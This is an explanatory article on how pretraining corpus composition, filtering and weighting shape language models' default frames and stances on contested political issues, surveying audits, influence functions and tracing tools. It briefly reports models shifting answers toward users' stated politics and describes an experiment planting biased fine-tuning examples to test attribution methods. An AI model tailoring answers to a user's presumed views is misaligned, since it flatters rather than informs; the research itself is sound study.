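# How Pretraining Data Shapes the Default Frames of Language Models

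## What is a frame, and how does a language model get a default one?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it, called the pretraining corpus. On contested matters such as a war, a strike or a border dispute, the corpus contains several competing accounts in unequal amounts. A model's default frame is the way it usually presents such a matter when the question does not call for any one of these accounts.

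Developers choose which documents go into a corpus and how often the model sees each one. These choices affect the model's default frame on a contested issue, even if nobody had that issue in mind. Researchers study the effect by auditing corpora, training models on deliberately different text, and questioning finished models. Most measure stance, meaning support for or opposition to a stated position, because it is easier to score than a frame.

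### Frames and the facts they share

The concept of a frame comes from research on news. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame a situation is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. A frame can define a problem, identify a cause, offer a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars were the problem, communist rebels the cause, "atheistic aggression" the judgement and American support for the other side the remedy. A text need not perform all four functions, and many sentences perform none of them.

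Two frames can share every fact. Here are two invented reports of one event:

> Police reopened the central square on Tuesday, ending a three-week protest that had kept sixty shops shut. They arrested forty people, and twelve people were injured. The protesters want parliament to repeal the new security law.

> Twelve people were injured and police arrested forty on Tuesday, when officers ended a three-week protest against the new security law and reopened the central square. The protesters want parliament to repeal the law. Sixty shops had stayed shut during the protest.

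A fact-checker would find no errors in either report. The first presents the blocked square as the problem and the protest as its cause, and the police have already provided the remedy. The second opens with the injured, presents the law as the cause, and leaves repeal as the obvious remedy. Neither report states a judgement, but most readers would judge the events differently depending on which one they read.

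Differences this small can change decisions. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as resulting in 400 deaths, which is the same outcome, 22% did.

What a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasizes. Entman observes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Such coverage can balance its two sides carefully and still stay within a single frame. A language model that answers every political question with a paragraph for each side can do the same, and a test that measures only support or opposition would score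 it as neutral.

### From a web page to a trained model

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole corpus.

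That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 of every 100 documents with the same opening continue with "operation" and 30 with "invasion", the best prediction is 70% for "operation" and 30% for "invasion". The objective doesn't measure which word is fairer or more accurate, and this is the basic reason that the mix of documents in a corpus can produce a default.

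Developers usually train a language model in stages. Most of the computing goes into pretraining on the full corpus. Midtraining follows, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills such as mathematics. The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first through supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and then through steps where it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers or to earn rewards. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. If that view is right, the base model already contains the competing accounts, though post-training may still change which one the model gives.

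The best-documented recent example is Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities published the data and code for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion, less than 2% as many. The last stage before post-training used long documents. Other developers use more text; *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens for a mid-sized model.

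A news report about the square could reach Olmo 3's training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has saved a copy. Software extracts the article from the page and drops the surrounding code. Rules then discard pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too much repetition, or contain common spam phrases. A language detector removes everything that is not in English, so it would normally remove a report in the protesters' own language. Of 252.6 billion pages, 38.8 billion remained after these steps.

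Ettinger and colleagues then deduplicated the data. They removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents, then near-copies, then long passages repeated across documents. This brought the total to 9.7 billion documents. A wire story that a hundred sites reprint under different headers should be reduced to roughly one document, no matter how many people read it. Rewritten versions of the same story are much more likely to remain.

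Classifiers then sort the remaining documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 quality tiers. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines "quality" as how useful a classifier predicts a document will be for pretraining, which is a proxy for later benchmark scores, not a measure of the document's intrinsic worth.

The last step is weighting. The Olmo 3 team trained many very small models on different mixes, estimated how each ingredient affected a set of test tasks, and picked the mix with the lowest predicted error. For web text, this procedure strongly favoured science and software. Within each topic, the team also repeated the best-scoring documents up to seven times and dropped the worst. A source's share of the training mix can therefore differ a good deal from its share of the available tokens. Computer code rose from about 1.5% to 6.9%, while general web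 pages fell from 87% to 76%. The team made all these choices to improve performance on the test tasks, without regard to how evenly the politics pages represented the parties to a dispute.

Other teams choose differently at each of these points. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) started from 184.9 billion documents and had 39.1 billion left after removing exact duplicates and blocklisted sites. Its own rules kept 87.3% of those, while the conventional rules would have kept 32.6%. Both sets of rules are ordinary engineering, but *CuraWeb*'s keep nearly three times as many documents.

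### A formula for the default

A simple formula connects all this to a model's answers. Write s for a source, meaning a publication or a group of similar ones:

P(frame | prompt) = Σₛ P(s | prompt) × P(frame | s, prompt)

The chance that an answer uses a given frame is the average of how often each source uses it, weighted by P(s | prompt), which is how likely source s is given the prompt. For a plain question about a subject, P(s | prompt) is proportional to the source's weight in training multiplied by the share of its text about that subject.

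State-coordinated text in real corpora is more concentrated in some topics than in others. In an invented example, state-aligned outlets supply a small share of the corpus overall but write heavily about one subject that no other source mentions.

| | State-aligned news | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all training tokens | 2% | 8% |
| Part of its text on the subject | 30% | 3% |
| Resulting share of all training tokens | 0.6% | 0.24% |
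| Share of the text on the subject | 71% | 29% |
| How often it uses frame A | 90% | 20% |

The state-aligned outlets have a quarter as many tokens as the other outlets but supply 71% of the relevant text. Frame A therefore appears in 70% of answers (0.71 × 90% + 0.29 × 20%). If the developer triples the weight of the other outlets' text, the state-aligned share of the relevant text falls to 45%, and frame A appears in 52% of answers. An audit of overall token shares alone would have missed the problem, because the other outlets already had four times as many tokens before the reweighting.

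The formula is an idealisation, but it draws on earlier work. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model has to infer what sort of author produced the text so far in order to predict the rest. Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed both, contradictions included. A small network trained on 10,000 of these documents, with no author labels, produced text that fitted the three types in proportions of 31%, 33% and 36%, close to their equal shares in the corpus. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state halfway through a document.

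Real text is messier, as Andreas says, since people write to achieve particular goals, and the beliefs behind their writing are too complicated to list as propositions. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, looked for something similar in a working assistant. They treated sources such as the BBC, the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars as hidden "agents", and proposed that a model infers from the question which group of agents it should sound like. The rival view is that a model repeats whichever statement was most frequent. A classifier given only the model's internal processing of a question could predict whether the coming answer would be truthful with an accuracy score (F1) of about 65%, which is better than chance but not impressive. A stronger result was that fine-tuning on true answers raised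 truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Learning a few hundred facts about one topic should not make answers about another more truthful, unless training had shifted the model towards a whole cluster of sources. Both results concern truthfulness, so applying them to frames is an inference.

*PICLe* (2024) uses a sum of the same form, with "personas" in place of sources. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to finished assistants. They propose that pretraining produces a large repertoire of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. They are unsure how complete this account is.

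The formula is probably least reliable for small sources. It implies that halving a small source's weight roughly halves its contribution, and that no source ever drops out entirely. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found sharp thresholds instead. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and counted how many the models memorised. For models of 410 million parameters, recall stayed near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, but jumped to 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. Smaller models at a 20% share still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a model gains more by using its parameters for the bulk of the text until the small source's share is large enough. The threshold falls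 as models grow. A frame that recurs across thousands of articles is also much easier to learn than thousands of unrelated birth dates, so these percentages should not transfer directly to frames. The results do suggest that a very small source can have less influence than its share would imply, and that tests on small models can be a poor guide to large ones.

### From a majority to a near-constant answer

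In the example so far, answers come out in the same proportions as the model's probabilities, but in practice they often do not. Before picking each token, the software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. As T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 1.

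If the choice of frame depended on a single token, "operation" or "invasion", a temperature of 0.2 would turn a 70% majority for frame A into 99% and a 52% majority into 60%. Always choosing the most likely token would turn both into 100%, so tripling the weight of the other news would appear to change nothing. The two frames become equally likely when that news has three and a third times its original weight, and just above that point the answer switches from always A to never A. A test that uses this setting can therefore show no effect from a large change in the corpus and a complete reversal from a tiny one.

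Stock phrases can also give a frame an advantage beyond its share of the text. If 40% of the relevant text uses frame A and always opens with the same phrase, while the other 60% is split evenly among three different openings, each of those three has a probability of 20%. The most likely opening then belongs to frame A, even though most of the text doesn't use that frame.

The prompt also matters, because P(s | prompt) depends on every word in it, not only on the subject. In the original example, suppose that half of the state-aligned articles use a certain name for the disputed territory, while only 5% of the other articles do. If a question contains that name, the probability of state-aligned news rises to 96% and the probability of frame A rises to 87%. If the question instead contains a rival name with the opposite pattern of use, the probability of frame A falls to 34%, even though the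 corpus is the same.

Language should have a similar but stronger effect, since many sources publish in only one language. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues, including the Kuril Islands, Kashmir and Crimea. When the parties to a dispute spoke different languages, answers tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. Changing the language was the most effective of the methods they tried for shifting a model's stance. They take this as a sign that some of the bias comes from pretraining data, which is plausible, but they had no access to the corpora, and post-training can also differ between languages. They measured which side an answer supported, not how it framed the dispute.

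### Measuring a default

The most natural test is to ask an open question and read the answer. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of that year's Swedish election, did this at scale by giving models neutrally worded prompts on 107 political propositions. It sorted each response into one of five categories or counted it as a refusal, and labeled a model as having a "clear tendency" when at least half of its responses fell into one category. The label covers both a 52% majority and a 99% majority, so the underlying shares are worth reading too.

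Open answers come closest to ordinary use, and they are the only common measure that could reveal all four of Entman's functions. Researchers mostly have another language model score them for stance, which adds a second source of error. Alali and colleagues checked 60 of their automatic labels by hand and found 58 correct, though their questions often had two named sides, which makes stance easier to label. Entman made a related criticism of human coders in 1993. He said they added up positive and negative statements as though all carried equal weight, so they failed to measure salience and missed the frame.

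Measuring agreement with statements takes less work. The researcher presents a statement and a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the results are easy to compare across models and with surveys of people. But language models have some tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, so a careful study includes reversed versions. Alali and colleagues, for instance, asked both whether Russia was justified in starting its 2022 campaign and whether it was unjustified. The format also forces an answer that might never appear in the model's free text, and it can only measure stance because the statement already defines the problem.

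Base models do not reliably answer questions, but researchers can take two sentences that differ only in framing and compute which one the model gives a higher probability. This method needs no judge and detects differences too small to change an actual answer. Joshi and colleagues used probabilities this way in an artificial arithmetic setting, where they tracked how much probability a small model gave to the true result as the named author became more reliable. However, probability also depends on sentence length and how common the individual words are, and a model may give one sentence a higher probability than the other while being unlikely to write either.

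In pairwise judgement, a person or a model compares two texts and picks the one that, for example, is more favourable to a government. People find this easier than giving scores, and it detects slight differences, but it only ranks the texts and can't show whether both are hostile or both share a frame. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) used this method to study what models have absorbed about sources. They gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names attached, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently picked certain outlets. The models with marked preferences produced very similar rankings, which Khan and colleagues tentatively attributed to shared web data. When asked directly which outlets were better, models sometimes gave rankings that matched their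 choices between stories and sometimes gave very different ones, so a model's stated preferences are a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

### How the question moves the answer

All of these methods need a prompt, and the prompt's wording itself affects the response. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Framing the Narrative*, testing ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one part of the study, they asked the same question in two vocabularies, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". In another, they built a premise into the question, such as pressure on public services or a contribution to economic growth. They measured stance on a five-point scale, using both multiple-choice replies and open answers. Three of the ten models scored the open answers.

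The models' stances moved towards the side the wording suggested. The average gap between opposing versions was 0.74 points for vocabulary and 1.14 for premises. Vocabulary alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven models with openly available weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models differed widely. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in under 1%. The premise gap is harder to interpret than the vocabulary gap because the opposing premises were separate statements, and a model can agree with both without contradiction.

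Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call this pattern ideological mimicry. The source formula predicts the vocabulary result, since each term points towards the publications that use it. But a model that post-training had made more likely to agree with its users would behave in much the same way, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. The second explanation gets some support from a test that kept the question the same and varied whether a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative. Answers again moved towards the user's side, differing by 0.61 to 1.48 points between the two biographies.

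The choice of measure also affected some of the study's results. For the seven open-weight models, multiple-choice and open answers fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6% of matched cases. The reversal rate in open answers ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored them, but the average shifts were nearly the same for every scorer.

A default frame is therefore always relative to some reference wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took their reference wording from national election surveys, which avoid openly partisan terms and are about as close to neutral as such questions get. Even so, wording that favoured the side they had designated "pro" moved answers 0.74 points from this baseline, while opposing wording moved them only 0.23, so the baseline answers were closer to those for the opposing wording. Two careful audits of the same model, each using questions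 its designers consider neutral, could thus report noticeably different defaults.

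## Which way do training corpora lean, and can a model's answer be traced to them?

If a model's default depends on how much of the relevant text takes each side, anyone with access to the corpus should be able to count that text and compare it with the model's answers. Few developers give outsiders that access, so the evidence comes mainly from a handful of corpora that are free to download, most of them in English. The studies mostly sort documents into left and right in roughly the American sense.

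### Counting left and right

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew random samples from six datasets. Two are Dolma 3, used for Olmo 3's pretraining, and Dolmino 3, used for its midtraining. RefinedWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, was used to train Falcon 2, another open model. The Pile, an older mixture of web text and other sources, was used to train Pythia, which is also open. The last two, from Olmo 3's post-training, are a set of example dialogues and a set of paired better and worse answers.

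Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were told to consider the document's vocabulary, the policies it favoured, and what it emphasised or left out. If one model chose neutral and the other chose a side, the side counted. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label counted.

About 5% of the pretraining documents were classified as political. Among these, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the corpus. In the post-training sets, they were 4.46 to 6.28 times as common, though those sets contain much less political text.

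The classifiers' mistakes limit how far these ratios can be trusted. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifiers on 2,923 human-labelled articles from popular American news sites. Each classifier recognised about half of the left-leaning articles and around 70% of the right-leaning ones, and mostly mistook the rest for neutral. This error makes the corpora look less left-leaning than they are. But the classifiers also assigned a side to about a tenth of the neutral articles. In a corpus that is 95% neutral, making that mistake on even 1% of neutral documents would produce about a fifth of everything labelled political. The real rate is probably well below a tenth, because most neutral web pages cover topics like programming or sport and are easier to recognise than neutral news. But we can't tell from a test on news articles how much lower it is.

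In a separate count, Ceron and colleagues did not use a document classifier. They took 94 popular American news outlets, marked each as left or right based on how people had labelled its articles, and searched for the outlets' web addresses in the corpora. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets 0.20%, so 85% of the matched documents came from the left. But 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would have drawn 79% of these documents from the left. In an earlier version of the study, which used the corpora of Olmo 2, the team corrected for this imbalance and found a left-leaning share of 59% to 65%, which is a milder lean than in the main count but in the same direction.

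The meanings of "left" and "right" also depend on the instructions to the classifiers, which listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the name used in American law. A document therefore looks slightly more left-leaning just for using the legal term.

### What a count of leanings leaves out

This audit would probably count both reports about the central square as neutral, since neither takes a recognisable party line. The neutral category includes both non-political text and political text with no obvious partisan slant. Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, and about 2% fell into a group on government and elections, which is not much less than the 5% labelled political. A frame that both parties share, or one that concerns a foreign dispute, would be in that group.

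The study contains some evidence about frames. In the Olmo 2 version, the team grouped political documents by topic and had GPT-5 summarise the main message on each side. On climate, right-leaning documents stressed economic stability, national sovereignty and the dangers of rapid regulation, while left-leaning ones stressed urgency, scientific authority and changes to the whole economy. On food and animals, right-leaning documents emphasised personal responsibility and stewardship, and left-leaning ones structural harm and suffering. These differences concern causes and remedies as well as support for a policy, so they are closer to Entman's sense of a frame than anything else in the audit. However, the evidence consists of a language model's summaries of short extracts, and nobody counted how often each frame occurred.

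Left- and right-leaning text also came from different mixes of sources. In the Olmo 2 pretraining corpus, blogs supplied much of the political text on both sides, but prominent news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were major sources on the left. Right-leaning text came more from blogs and from online communities such as FreeRepublic. In the midtraining corpus, right-leaning text was almost entirely blog posts, and its sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research. A model asked a question in the formal language of a newspaper is more likely to draw on newspaper text, so its answer might lean further left than the overall ratio suggests, though nobody has tested this directly.

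### Comparing a corpus with its model

Ceron and colleagues then scored both documents and models on eight policy issues. A classifier judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy. A corpus's score is the number of supporting documents minus opposing ones, divided by their total, so it runs from −1 to +1. The scores below use the study's counts for RefinedWeb and two of Olmo 2's datasets.

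| Policy | Olmo 2 pretraining corpus | RefinedWeb | Olmo 2 example dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | +0.60 | +0.59 | +0.94 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, equality) | +0.58 | +0.52 | +0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | +0.53 | +0.36 | +0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.71 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.39 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.67 |
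| Free-market economic policy | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.53 |

The dialogues are more one-sided than the web text on most issues, but some of their scores are based on very few documents. For example, only 73 took a position on restrictive financial policy.

The team scored the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They used six versions of each statement, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, combined every version with 12 prompts, and sampled each combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance was the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by their total, and statements it answered inconsistently counted for less.

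The scores of models and datasets had a mean correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. So the models tended to support the policies that their training documents supported.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each rests on only eight points, one per issue. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The base models' stances were also weak because their answers often contradicted each other, and Pythia's stances showed no significant correlation with the Pile.

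A more basic problem is that any left-leaning model will correlate strongly with any left-leaning corpus, whether or not the model trained on it, because the left typically supports four of the eight policies and opposes the other four. The pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, even though different teams filtered them differently. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering and curation make little difference to the overall political direction of web text. The high correlation also means that the method could hardly distinguish a model's own corpus from another.

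Corpora that lean the same way can still differ in how strongly they lean. The Pile and Dolma 3 differed significantly in the strength of their stance on five of the eight issues. Such differences barely affect a correlation, but the source formula implies that they should change how often a model gives each answer.

The scores can also depend on the classifier. In the earlier version of the study, the pretraining corpora scored against an open foreign policy, one of the eight points, while the models scored in favour. Ceron and colleagues suggested that this was because the documents were about subjects like Guantánamo and the Middle East, whereas the statements put to the models were mostly about the European Union. In the later counts, made with newer classifiers, the same documents scored in favour.

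If the documents caused the models' stances, we would expect the corpora and the models to lean the same way, and they do. This agreement doesn't show causation, but opposite leans would have been evidence against it.

### The corpus or the public?

A model might also resemble its corpus because both resemble public opinion. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) tried to separate resemblance to the corpus from resemblance to public opinion, using 32 US Supreme Court cases. For each case, an existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the court. In the case on whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, 54% of all respondents agreed with the court, compared with 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

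Xu and colleagues asked eight models the same questions, 30 times per case. They also searched five open corpora for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. Like the survey, these ratings measure stance.

Two versions of the first Olmo model correlated with their own pretraining corpus at 0.57 and 0.63, and significantly less with the general public, Democrats, Republicans or the justices. These results are the most informative because the Olmo models are the only ones in the study known to have trained on exactly the corpus they were compared with. The estimates are also less noisy than those from eight issues because they use 32 cases, though the interval around 0.63 still runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.

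The other models fit the pattern less well. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open corpus used in place of its undisclosed training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats. Xu and colleagues used a test for comparing two correlations that share a variable, and found that this gap could easily be due to chance. The multilingual model BLOOMZ matched none of the corpora listed for it, perhaps because much of its training text was not in English. An older model, T0, correlated significantly only with the general public.

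The oddest case is GPT-4o, which matched three of the open corpora better than it matched any human group, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Its corpus may resemble the open ones, which is likely for ordinary web text, but the way the documents were rated could also explain the match. Llama 3 70B rated documents and was also one of the models tested. If language models tend to read legal arguments in a similar way, its ratings would make every corpus look a little more like every model. Model and human ratings of 80 documents had a rank correlation of 0.68, which is good but leaves room for such an effect.

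*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined C4, a widely used web corpus that Google's T5 and PaLM models drew on. It used language models in several personas to rate text on 15 political topics, for both general leaning and stance. C4 leaned left most strongly on social questions such as abortion, gender equality and LGBTQ rights, which agrees with Ceron and colleagues. It was fairly balanced on economic topics, whereas Ceron and colleagues found that documents against free-market policies outnumbered those in favour by about three to one in the corpora in the table above. The choice of topics, the personas or the corpus itself could explain the difference. The study also found a link between the corpus's leaning and models' answers, and tested how fine-tuning affects those answers. It concludes that bias in web text can carry over into models.

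The audits all show that open English web corpora lean left on social issues. Their results are much less consistent on how far the corpora lean and on economic issues. The audits can only match whole corpora to whole models, so tracing a single answer to particular documents requires other methods.

### Searching for the words of an answer

The simplest way to trace an answer to the training corpus is to search the corpus for the answer's wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for three Olmo models within a few seconds. For one of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

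It can do this because of an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Even with trillions of positions, this takes about forty steps.

OLMoTrace starts at each word of an answer and finds the longest passage from there that also occurs in the training data. It discards passages that lie inside longer ones, then keeps the passages with the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage, then ranks all the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. A language model rated the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

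*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the process with a short biography of Celine Dion, many passages of which appear in the training data, and describes this as a way to identify memorised content. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, warning that users shouldn't treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A model could have learned the same phrase from many other pages or composed it itself.

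Rewording is a serious obstacle to tracing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell far behind another method because each new name broke the match into short pieces that also appeared in many unrelated files.

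A frame can survive much heavier rewording than that. Suppose a model writes that "officers restored public access after weeks of disruption". This sentence uses the same frame as the first report about the square but shares almost no phrases with it. A sentence about forty arrests, however, would match both reports, because they share the same facts. So an exact search can miss the documents a frame came from and return documents that use the opposite frame.

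Search is more useful when a frame has its own vocabulary. A researcher can count how often each of two rival names for a territory appears in a corpus, or how often "operation" and "invasion" appear near the name of a war. These counts roughly estimate the shares in the source formula, but they don't identify which documents influenced a particular answer.

### Testing for memorised text

In a memorisation test, a researcher gives a model the opening of a document and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the original. If the matching text is too long and unusual to be a plausible coincidence, the model must have been trained on that document or a copy of it. The test needs no access to the corpus, so researchers have used it to look for Chinese state news in commercial models.

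A model's failure to recite a source's text is little evidence that it didn't learn from that source. Models mostly memorise passages that they see many times, and deduplication removes many of the repeats, so a model could learn from a hundred thousand articles and be unable to recite any of them. A model that does recite a stock phrase from a ministry's statement may have learned it from reports that criticise the ministry. The test can show that a source's words reached the model, but not whether the model follows the source's framing when it answers a plain question.

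### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if a certain document had not been in the training data. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the document, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard approximation:

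I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the answer to explain. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the document's loss changes with a small change in that parameter. Together these numbers describe the direction in which training on the document moved the parameters. ∇L(z′) is the same list for the answer, and the superscript T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added. A large positive total means that the document pushed the model towards this answer, so removing the document would make the answer less probable.

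H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus rises as the parameters move away from their final values. Where the loss rises sharply, a single document can't move a parameter far, because doing so would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. The inverse, H⁻¹, adjusts for this. Suppose a model has two parameters and the answer depends equally on both. One document pushes on the first parameter, and another pushes just as hard on the second. If the loss rises four times as sharply along the first parameter, the second document has four times the influence.

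For a model with seven billion parameters, the matrix H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers simplify it or leave it out. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. Retraining with the documents in a different random order can also change a model more than removing one document does.

The formula also scores documents one at a time, which matters especially for frames. If ten thousand articles present a protest as a problem of public order, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a tiny score, even though removing all ten thousand might change the model's default frame completely. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the one-document approach tends to miss such group effects.

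They also tested whether influence functions find the right documents. They picked a property, such as a rule of grammar or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained two small models, one with the sentences containing that property and one without, to confirm that the model learned it from them. Then they checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the method and the size of the model.

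Earlier results that Sindlinger and colleagues review are also mixed. In models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study, plain keyword search was better than influence scores at finding documents that stated a fact. A third found that ordinary influence scores pick out documents about the general subject of a question rather than those with the trait under study. For a question about the square, they would pick out articles about it from both sides.

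One possible remedy is to compare two answers. Sindlinger and colleagues calculate a document's influence on a correct sentence and subtract its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, which cancels out whatever the two have in common. The same subtraction would suit a pair of sentences that differ only in frame. But in *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) had trouble using influence scores on a closely related problem. They wrote pairs of short passages about animals that differed in one feature of style. For instance, one passage calls freeing trapped animals a "moral duty" and its partner calls it a "protocol". The difference in influence scores within a pair was mostly noise.

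Fine-tuning gave them clearer results, revealing an effect that influence scores had been too noisy to detect. They fine-tuned one copy of a small base model on 100 passages with a given feature and another on the 100 partner passages, then compared how strongly each preferred answers sympathetic to animals. The two answers to each question used nearly the same vocabulary, so a preference for certain words could not explain the result. Moral vocabulary, emotion words and confident assertions all strengthened the preference for sympathetic answers, while hedged language weakened it. In a model about seven times as large, most of the effects went in the same direction, but several were much smaller. The experiment measured stance rather than frame, and did so after fine-tuning on a tiny set of texts, though some of the pairs come close to a change of frame.

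The set-up in *f-INE* (2025) could provide a fairer test of influence methods on slanted text. It adds 50 biased examples about a politician to an otherwise clean fine-tuning set, which makes the model more negative about that person. Because the researchers know which examples they planted, they can check whether a method finds them. A slanted example can give the user the requested facts and still supply a judgement. One answers a request for two of Joe Biden's diplomatic initiatives by naming two, then adds that critics consider them more optics than effective change.

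### What publishers withhold and developers keep secret

All these methods start with an existing corpus, but publishers increasingly decide what is available for it. A crawler usually gets only the headline and a few sentences of a paywalled article. A website can also use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away, and Common Crawl complies. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many people don't know their writing is in web corpora. Publishers with lawyers and technical staff are better able to find out and object.

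The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who audit training data, found in 2024 that new robots.txt rules had fully closed off at least 5% of the tokens in C4 within about a year. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sites, the rules had closed off at least 28%. These pages were open when C4's makers collected them, so a new crawl that obeyed the rules would produce a different corpus.

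Such losses will probably be uneven, because newspapers that depend on subscriptions have a reason to block crawlers, while government outlets and campaign groups generally want as many readers as possible. In the earlier invented example, state-aligned outlets supplied 71% of the text on one subject and frame A appeared in 70% of answers. If half of the other news became unavailable, the state-aligned share would rise to 83% and frame A would appear in 78% of answers, even with no new state-aligned articles. The effect on the balance of left and right is harder to predict. In Olmo 2's corpora, prominent news outlets supplied a larger share of the left-leaning text than of the right-leaning text, so blocking by newspapers could make future corpora less left-leaning. The change might be small, because most of the political text came from blogs.

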